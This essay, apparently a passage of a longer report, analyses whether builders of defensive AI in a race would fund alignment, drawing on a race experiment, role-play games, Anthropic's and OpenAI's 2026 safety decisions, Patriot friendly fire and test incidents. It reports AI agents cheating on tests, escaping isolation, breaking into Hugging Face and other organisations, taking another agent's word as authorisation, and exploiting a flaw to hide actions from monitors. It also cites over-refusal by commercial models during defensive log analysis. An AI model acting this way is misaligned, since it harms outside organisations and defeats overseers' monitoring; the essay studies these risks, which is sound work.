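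AI assistance may make safety research much more productive. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers told Leike's team that they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If output is proportional to staff, the tools were raising each person's output by about 11–33%, which was useful but far too little to fit years of work into months. The tools have improved since, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study did in hours what might have taken a person weeks.

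But those agents could test a method in half an hour, and Chen and colleagues point out that some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days. If each experiment took three days, five agents would need 90 days to test 150 methods, which is nearly half of the seven-month American lead. Running more experiments at once would require more compute. Developers of new capabilities usually get quicker feedback, so Chen and colleagues fear that alignment may improve more slowly than capability even when AI does the research for both.

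An essay on OpenAI's website predicts that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, where AI increasingly drives its own development. Its author worries that nobody is prepared for this. Even faster safety research would then have to keep up with AI systems that keep changing.

### Whether a racing builder would pay

Even a builder in a race will do some alignment work, because a defensive agent that ignores orders is useless. But the builder will probably do too little of the kind that would reveal faults in a much stronger successor. And if better safety methods make a more powerful system acceptable, the builder may use them to move faster.

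Optimistic estimates of alignment risk often assume more effort than a race would allow. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could be as low as 7% if governments have the will to coordinate internationally and developers invest heavily in safety. He considers the risk "very elastic to how much people try". A racing state has given up that coordination, so it cannot use his 7% as an estimate of its own risk.

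Current spending gives a rough idea of how hard companies are trying. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, though the company based this on approximate labels. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then for work on aligning superintelligence over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and others asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. These figures measure different things, so they cannot be compared exactly, but Anthropic's share is much smaller than the 31% or 46% of all compute in the table above.

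A government that builds a defensive AI has no customers, but it can take compute for safety research from the ministries and military units that already use its AI, or from capability research. The first option weakens today's defences and the second delays the new system. A government that feels threatened will find both hard to accept. It may also struggle to justify the expense, because everyone can see a missed deadline but not the results of successful safety work.

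Developers can still decide to slow down despite the disadvantages. OpenAI promises in the essay on its website to stop further scaling on its own if necessary, and it has already cancelled one release.

### Evidence that would support the reply

If alignment is solvable, methods that work on one generation of models should keep working on the next, including against faults that nobody trained the models to avoid. Developers could predict how a new model will behave in unfamiliar situations and publish how often they were right. It would be especially convincing if independent teams could reliably find dangerous goals that other researchers had secretly trained into a model. Another good average score on familiar audits would be much weaker evidence.

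To show that there is enough time, a builder could record how long it takes to bring each new model below a fixed level of risk. If it produces a new model every four months but needs six months to make each one safe, it falls two months further behind with each model. If the time needed drops below four months and stays there as the models become more capable, the claim that alignment can be solved at speed becomes much more credible. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that a project choose such measures of progress and forecast whether it will finish in time, so that, if not, it can stop before a catastrophe.

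Evidence that a builder would put safety first in a race has to come from times when doing so sets it back. A company that spends generously on safety while it is well ahead may stop when a competitor catches up. Much stronger evidence would be a builder delaying a system it badly wanted, with a rival close behind, because outside examiners were not satisfied.

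## Whether people and laboratories cut safety when rivals are close

The race models predict that builders take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. The leading laboratories' conduct in 2026 seems partly to support this prediction and partly to contradict it. In February Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, partly because competitors might not stop. In August and September OpenAI twice interrupted training of its most capable models, although its competitors were only months behind. An experiment and a long series of role-playing games give some idea of how people behave in such races when the stakes are lower.

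### An experiment with pairs of players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied 338 paid participants recruited through the research website Prolific. Each participant played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's last choice, earnings, risk and progress. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last.

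The player who got further won 100 points, and players who finished level split them. Unsafe development also earned more points in each round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. At the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk.

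Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before they collected the data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected unsafe choices to depend on players' general attitude to risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice between gambles. But players chose unsafe development about equally often at both risk levels, and their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a 10% group. After the first round, players in the two riskier groups were somewhat more careful than those in the 10% group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

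The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The table shows a player's average earnings in a race of exactly nine rounds against a rival who always chooses safe development. The calculations are not from the paper.

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
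| Always unsafe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |

A single unsafe step wins the whole prize at little risk, even when the maximum risk is 90%. The best response to a careful rival is to be slightly less careful, as in the race-to-the-precipice model. The rival can do the same, so a sensible player gives more weight to what the rival does than to the maximum risk.

The participants seem to have imitated their opponents. This was the clearest pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found when they looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions made after the first round. If a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen safe development, the odds of the player choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it (a coefficient of 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Players who began with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make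 unsafe choices later.

The evidence that closeness matters is weaker, although the paper's title emphasises it. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead lowered the leader's odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). When the leader had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent a safe one, the coefficients imply that each step of lead raised the leader's odds of another unsafe choice by about 19%.

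Players who fell behind also had a reason other than fear of losing to choose unsafe development. Setbacks struck only those who won or tied, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the higher payments without risk. A builder that is losing a real race still faces risk, because its system can escape. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how reckless laggards are.

A more serious limitation is that every participant had a rival. Without a solo group for comparison, the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. Participants could lose only their earnings from a short online task, and one player's setback never harmed the other. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge these limits and warn that their exploratory results are associations that do not isolate causes.

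They also simulated a population in which players imitate successful strategies. At a maximum risk of 10%, the most successful strategy was to choose unsafe development every time. At 60%, it was to start with an unsafe choice and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, to start with a safe choice and then copy the opponent. But the simulation matched the participants best when a strategy's success only weakly influenced whether players imitated it. At that setting, a player switches to a strategy that earns 50 points more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Retaliation can thus arise from the incentives of a race, but much of the participants' behavior looks random.

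### Forty-three simulated races

Role-playing games can include alliances, secrecy and disasters that harm everyone. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, which three of the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, and it may keep either decision secret. When a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll usually decides whether the system is safe.

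Most of the games had 8 to 12 players, and few of the groups consisted of novices. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. In at least ten, more than half of the players already worked in those fields. Four of the groups came from AI companies.

The companies in the game usually raced each other. They told governments that safety was important but put most of their own research into capability, and turned to safety only when the most advanced AI was within reach. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, at least one usually broke the agreement in secret. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every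 game.

The players' haste is more striking because one would expect people who know and worry about AI risk to be more cautious than the average official. But the races come partly from the game's rules, which set conditions for victory and make companies race ahead unless governments act early. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a team that waited would probably have gained nothing. The players' decisions also put no lives at risk.

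The same three people helped design the game, ran it, decided the outcomes of players' actions and interpreted the results. They had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied largely on memory for the rest. They found that players on the Chinese team dealt with catastrophic risk more consistently than those on the American team. Since most of the games took place in Britain, the United States and continental Europe, this finding is evidence of how Western players imagine China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the biases in their method. The games can help identify ways a race could go wrong, but they cannot show how often it would. They do suggest that understanding the danger is not enough to make people wait.

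### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has written down how its caution depends on its competitors. Its first safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops that commitment. An appendix to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out when the company will still delay a "highly capable" model, one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons or AI.

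| State of the competition | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor is close and cannot make that argument | No commitment to delay |

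This resembles the leader's decision in the race-to-the-precipice model, except that that leader drops all precautions when it has no lead. The company promises to keep its current protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Its old policy limited the absolute risk from its own models, while the new one gives more weight to the risk they add to everyone else's. That reasoning becomes dangerous if every company adopts it. Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation of a race to the bottom, and writes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

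Anthropic (2026) gives reasons besides competition, explaining that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards. Its executives have nevertheless stressed competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

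The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to cross the same threshold. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause. They also say the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. They therefore prefer the new policy on balance, but fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

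Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, so the change is evidence of what the company expects to do under pressure, not of what it has done. In the autumn, with its American competitors close, it delayed training its next model, which the policy does not require of a company in that position. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors when it revised the policy in July.

Competition has also sometimes raised standards. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have one. Players in the experiment became more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had chosen it. Even in the race-to-the-precipice model, the leader can take more precautions without falling behind if its nearest rival takes more.

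### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. The company said it did so because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and because early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

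OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The standards include automated monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company had previously monitored only the work it considered most dangerous.

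A second pause followed in September, after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause applied to OpenAI's most capable models and lasted 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October and that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October.

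OpenAI used the time to have teams of its own agents try to break out of the training environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that gave models limited internet access. OpenAI fixed them and now trains its most capable models without any internet access. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified this.

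OpenAI also shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Giving up a product while competitors are close behind is better evidence of restraint than briefly pausing training. But OpenAI's own staff judged the model unready, so the case does not show that a laboratory would accept the same verdict from outsiders.

### Why a racing laboratory might stop

The pauses show that laboratories can be cautious despite competition, which few of the race models rule out. In the race-to-the-precipice model, the leader still takes some precautions, but fewer than it would without a competitor. Nobody knows how long OpenAI would have paused without competitors.

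OpenAI's pauses were also short. They lasted 25 days in total, and delayed its progress by less if the work that continued was useful. Even a 25-day delay would use up about 12% of a seven-month national lead over China, or 27% of a three-month lead over an American competitor. A laboratory that was ahead could pause that long and still expect to win, which is how the race-to-the-precipice model would explain the pauses. Anthropic's policy openly follows the same logic. However, OpenAI's August statement doesn't mention a lead, and no report links the timing of either pause to a change in how close its rivals were.

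Fear of a disaster that would harm everyone could also make a laboratory stop, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Amodei's warnings and Anthropic's delay fit this explanation well. OpenAI's September pause fits it less well, because the company resumed once it had closed the leaks, without claiming to have solved alignment. It gave the current state of alignment research as one reason to keep its models off the internet. It seems to have decided that it could contain the danger, at least for the time being.

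A laboratory may simply want to avoid harm to itself. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another attack could bring lawsuits and lost customers. Cutting off its models' internet access helps prevent another attack. It also protects OpenAI's own network from its agents, which any developer would want with or without a race. This explanation fits Han and co-authors' earlier model, in which the risk falls only on the developer that skips its precautions. But OpenAI's August statement does not mention liability, so this motive is an inference from what the company did.

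Business Standard reports that the incidents and a series of warnings from within the industry brought the AI safety debate into the mainstream. In terms of the race-to-the-precipice model, this public pressure also makes precautions less of a disadvantage, because a careless laboratory may lose customers, staff or political support. Companies that respond to it may prefer visible, cheap measures.

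Some of the recent support for slowing down has required little of the companies involved. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with it, publicly backed Amodei's call in September. Later that month six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so signing it doesn't distinguish companies that hope to stop from those that expect to race. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, proposing that developers be required to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company published the paper on 28 September, three days before it resumed its own training.

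Timing alone cannot separate these explanations, because both of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident, and an incident increases fear, legal exposure and public pressure at once. The company's actions during the pauses are more informative. It concentrated on keeping its models away from other people's computers, and it restarted within weeks. This looks most like the behavior of a company that would bear the consequences of its own failures, while Anthropic's written policy looks most like that of a leader that will give up part of its lead but not all of it. Both readings are tentative because they rest on a handful of decisions by two companies.

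Like a government facing a rival, OpenAI also has a defensive reason to keep its pauses short. It expects AI models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models". During the August pause, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI cannot easily stop improving its models if it needs them to defend against other people's models.

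A state that builds a defensive AI in secret would feel this urgency without some of the pressures that may have restrained OpenAI. It has no customers to lose, it can shield itself from most lawsuits, and it faces no public objection to incidents it keeps secret. It would pause only if it feared its own system or believed it was far enough ahead.

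## Recorded harm from builders' own systems and from the threats they were meant to meet

Some evidence supports a builder's fear of its own system. An automatic air defence has shot down its own side's aircraft, and AI agents have escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' networks. Real attacks carried out mostly by AI also support a builder's fear of its rivals. All of these incidents are small compared with the disasters builders worry about, and one of the largest supports both fears.

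### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air defence system that detects aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire at them with little human involvement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

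The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas under Patriot protection. The batteries engaged all nine, stopping eight and probably the ninth, and none of the missiles killed anyone or caused any damage. US batteries engaged eleven targets in total, these nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of the targets were friendly.

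The batteries killed three people on their own side, and the nine missiles they engaged killed none. The batteries saved more lives than they took if those missiles would otherwise have killed more than three people. That seems likely, because one hit on a crowded camp could have killed dozens.

*Patriots hold your applause* (2003) summarises a less favourable assessment by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information. She pointed out that none of the missiles was a Scud, the type that Patriots had struggled to hit in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's missiles in 2003 were slower and easier to shoot down, and the Patriots could not handle its low-flying cruise missiles. These limits are a good reason not to expect the same success against a stronger enemy. They matter less for the count of lives, because a missile that is easy to shoot down can still kill people if nobody shoots it down.

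Even if the batteries saved more lives than they took, the Army might have been able to make the same interceptions without the accidents. The Defense Science Board found several causes of the accidents. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and some batteries had weak communication links even to their own headquarters. The batteries' operating procedure was also "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

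That procedure suited the heavy missile attack the Army had prepared for, in which people would be too slow. The attack in Iraq was much smaller, and allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, the procedure endangered allied pilots, because even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, friendly aircraft would have made up about 0.2% of their targets instead of 18%.

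John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory was on a team that a general asked to explain how the Army had got into this situation. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) traces the accidents to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. (MANPRINT is an Army programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes mistook one kind of target for another, but developers did not fully correct the fault and operators did not learn about it in training. After the Patriots' apparent success in 1991, the units' culture encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question.

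Over 25 years the Army automated more and more of the crews' work, but it kept training them in routine drills and often put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that controllers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft.

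Soldiers officially supervised the Patriots, but they had learned to accept whatever the software recommended. Hawley's team and the Defense Science Board both wanted operators to have more control and better training in using it. The accidents are weak evidence about misalignment, because a Patriot battery does not choose its own intermediate steps. But the Army gradually lost effective control of a weapon without anyone deciding to give it up, which makes the accidents better evidence about supervision.

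### Why superiority is not security

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, argues in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that keeping people "in the loop" to supervise newer technologies brings little benefit, and less as time goes on. He wrote the paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Danzig's main argument is that pursuing military superiority through such systems can increase the danger from accidents on both sides. Armed forces seek better technology than their enemies partly to deter attack, but deterrence works only on people who are deciding whether to do harm, so it does not prevent accidents. Danzig expects complex and opaque new systems to bring accidents, sabotage and effects that no designer intended, so the United States will sometimes lose control of what it creates. Its rivals will also copy its inventions, and they will probably spend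 less on safety.

In the inequality used earlier, superiority may raise *p*, the builder's own risk, and lower *r*, the reduction in the threat. Suppose a new system cuts the chance of a deliberate attack from 20% to 10%, but rivals copy it and their chance of a serious accident rises from 2% to 8%. The builder has then reduced the total threat by about four percentage points instead of ten. These numbers are invented, and Danzig thinks nobody can estimate the risks reliably. He bases his expectation on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks.

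Danzig wants the United States to design systems that fail less harmfully, plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and help its opponents control their own technology, but he does not conclude that it should stop building. More recently, in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he has also called for speed, saying that the Pentagon does not need a wake-up call about AI but needs to "get out of bed". The two positions are compatible if the Pentagon can adopt AI for defence faster without neglecting what happens when the systems fail.

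### AI agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, leaving out many of the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure their abilities. The models were not part of a defence system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work in isolation began to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

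The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login details. Some of them copied private test data into a public dataset. They also took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild servers and replace login details. OpenAI's agents also disabled one of OpenAI's own internal services and later gained full control of a research cluster, though the company reports no effect on customer data or products.

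Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. They were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not make the check they were worried about, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

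Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to join, while others recognised this and carried on. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent told it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. In a defensive system made up of many agents, one agent's bad decision could spread to the others in the same way.

OpenAI later repeated the test with the setup it uses for customers and found that attacks on infrastructure could become more than 100 times less common. It also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own findings, made with hindsight, but they suggest that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. Some danger would remain even with them. If unprotected agents attacked outside systems in one run out of 100, a hundredfold reduction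 would leave about one attack in every 10,000 runs, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests.

OpenAI staff noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, nine days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

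Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that these tests also measured skill at attack, not defence. Anthropic had switched off its usual filters and monitoring but had not removed the models' safety training. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment.

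Three organisations bore most of the harm. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 systems ran in about an hour, and used what it obtained to get into a security company's network. An unreleased model broke into a third company's application. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

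The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but rejected it, partly because the date on the computers was 2026. The unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three incidents in different circumstances are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic regards the incidents as failures of its test procedures more than of alignment, because the models were acting on false information while doing what it had asked. That should be little reassurance to the builder of a defensive system, since an agent with the wrong list of enemy computers can do serious damage while trying to obey, just as the Patriots did when they misclassified two aircraft.

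*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a fourth case in which a Claude model entered someone else's systems without permission. *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got past the controls on an Australian Medicare statistics website and opened non-public files. Nobody found any patient records among them. India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, reported that agents under test had reached confidential data at Indian organisations (The Hacker News, *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing*, 2026).

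### Attacks by others

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Because the attackers could use an American model, they did not need a Chinese one as good as the best American ones. A builder that sells access to its models may therefore strengthen the threat it wants to defend against.

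The agency in India also warned that criminals were abusing AI agents. In December 2026 an autonomous AI agent tried to obtain cloud login details from Perplexity, an AI search company. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that Perplexity blocked the agent, but that related attacks obtained cloud login details from two other companies.

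It can be hard to tell an enemy's attack from another builder's accident. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that its systems had been breached, it did not know which model had attacked it or who was responsible. It wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had predicted. Until OpenAI came forward five days later, anyone counting such incidents would have listed this one as a deliberate attack and a reason to build stronger AI defences. It then became the best-known example of a developer losing control of its own agents.

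It was a threat to Hugging Face even if OpenAI hadn't intended one. A government could make a more dangerous version of this mistake if an escaped agent from a foreign company's test broke into a power grid. The government might think a rival state had attacked and rush to deploy its own system, or retaliate.

Rivals can lose control of their systems too. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. This supports the fear that a rival's accident could harm a builder even if no one deliberately attacks it. But the escape happened in a British test, and it doesn't show how often such a model would escape in ordinary use. Nor is it evidence that Moonshot is more careless than OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models also escaped. In the 10% and 20% example, the case for building first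 was much stronger if the rival was more likely than the builder to lose control. The incidents so far do not show that rivals are more likely to do so.

OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. If OpenAI is right, the number of possible attackers will grow, and deterrence will do little against people nobody can identify. That would strengthen the case for defence, though not necessarily for autonomous defence.

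### What AI has done for defenders

Hugging Face used AI to discover and investigate the July intrusion. A language model helped pick out the security alerts that mattered. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, worked out the order of events and identified which login details the attackers had touched. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

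The benefit was real but limited. By the time the company responded, the attackers had spent a weekend moving through several of its internal clusters. The AI sorted alerts and analysed records, while Hugging Face's staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the servers and replaced the login details. In the terms used at the start, the AI system was closer to an advisory tool than to a defensive autonomous AI.

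Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models for the analysis, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender submitting attack records from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

Defenders therefore have good reason to want models with fewer restrictions, but the OpenAI and Anthropic models that escaped were also running with fewer restrictions. A builder can, however, remove some safeguards and keep others. An agent that reads records of an attack must not refuse to discuss harmful code, but it does not need internet access or permission to change anything. Hugging Face's experience supports relaxing refusals while keeping isolation and monitoring in place.

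The software registry where Mythos 5 published its harmful package had security systems that removed the package without waiting for a person. But one of the 15 systems that ran it was a security company's automatic scanner, which was meant to check new software for danger. Running the package gave the model the company's login details and access to more of its network. The scanner harmed its owner without being misaligned, because it treated a package it was supposed to examine as safe.

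OpenAI also wants its monitoring to stop dangerous activity automatically. This is comparatively safe to automate, because staff can restart a wrongly stopped experiment and OpenAI loses some time and computing power. A defensive agent that wrongly attacks a foreign network or disconnects a hospital may do serious harm before anyone notices. The best evidence that autonomous defence helps comes from narrow actions like removing a package or, in the Patriots' case, shooting down a missile. None of these cases tested whether a general agent with wide powers would protect a network better than people who use AI to advise them.

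### Comparing the two sides

The table sets the recorded harm side by side.

| Case | Harm from builders' own systems | Harm from the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Patriots in Iraq, 2003 | Three crew members killed, two aircraft lost | None from the nine missiles engaged |
| AI agents, 2025–26 | Break-ins at Hugging Face, at organisations in Anthropic's tests and at the Medicare portal, among others | Spying on a few of about 30 organisations, login details taken from two companies |
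| Superintelligence | None, since nobody has built one | None, for the same reason |

Uneven disclosure may explain why, in the middle row, builders' own agents appear to have done at least as much damage as attackers' agents. Developers disclose accidents in tests more readily than attackers disclose attacks, and victims may not know that anything has happened. Suppose the public hears about 80% of escapes from tests but only 10% of attacks by AI agents. Eight known cases of each would then mean ten escapes and 80 attacks. Nobody knows the real percentages. Escapes can also stay hidden. Anthropic found its cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and it has urged other developers to search their own records.

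The investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Three outside researchers spent six days at the company, which could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. METR also admits that it tried not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to be able to trace such behaviour back to training and check whether a developer's planned remedies would work.

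The test results also do not measure *p* for a defensive system in ordinary use. If a ministry's agent carried out 100 tasks a day and broke into an outside system as often as Claude did in Anthropic's tests, it would do so about once every eight months. But Anthropic had told its models to attack and had switched off some of their safeguards, so a well-protected defensive agent should break in less often. If a hurried builder gave its agent wider access and less monitoring, the rate might be higher.

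The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence for either side. An event with a 5% chance of happening each year has an 86% chance of not happening in three years, so a few years without a catastrophe cannot show whether the annual risk is small or zero. Even a small risk can outweigh all the harm recorded so far if the potential loss is large enough. This applies to both a builder's own superintelligence and a rival's.

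The incidents do show that a builder can lose control of its agents without knowing it, for more than a week in OpenAI's case and about three months in Anthropic's. A plan that relies on people to step in when something goes wrong must allow for such delays. The Army and OpenAI had also seen signs of trouble beforehand, so more tests would not have helped them much unless someone had acted on the results.

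Outsiders have also borne most of the harm from builders' AI agents. Suppose an agent saves its builder $200,000 a year in losses from attacks but has a 5% chance each year of an escape that would cost the builder $1 million and outsiders $9 million. The builder's expected loss from an escape is $50,000 a year, so it gains by running the agent. The total expected loss is $500,000 a year, which is more than the agent saves. A government has more reason than a company to count losses to its own citizens, but it may still ignore losses abroad, such as those that AI agents caused in Australia and India.
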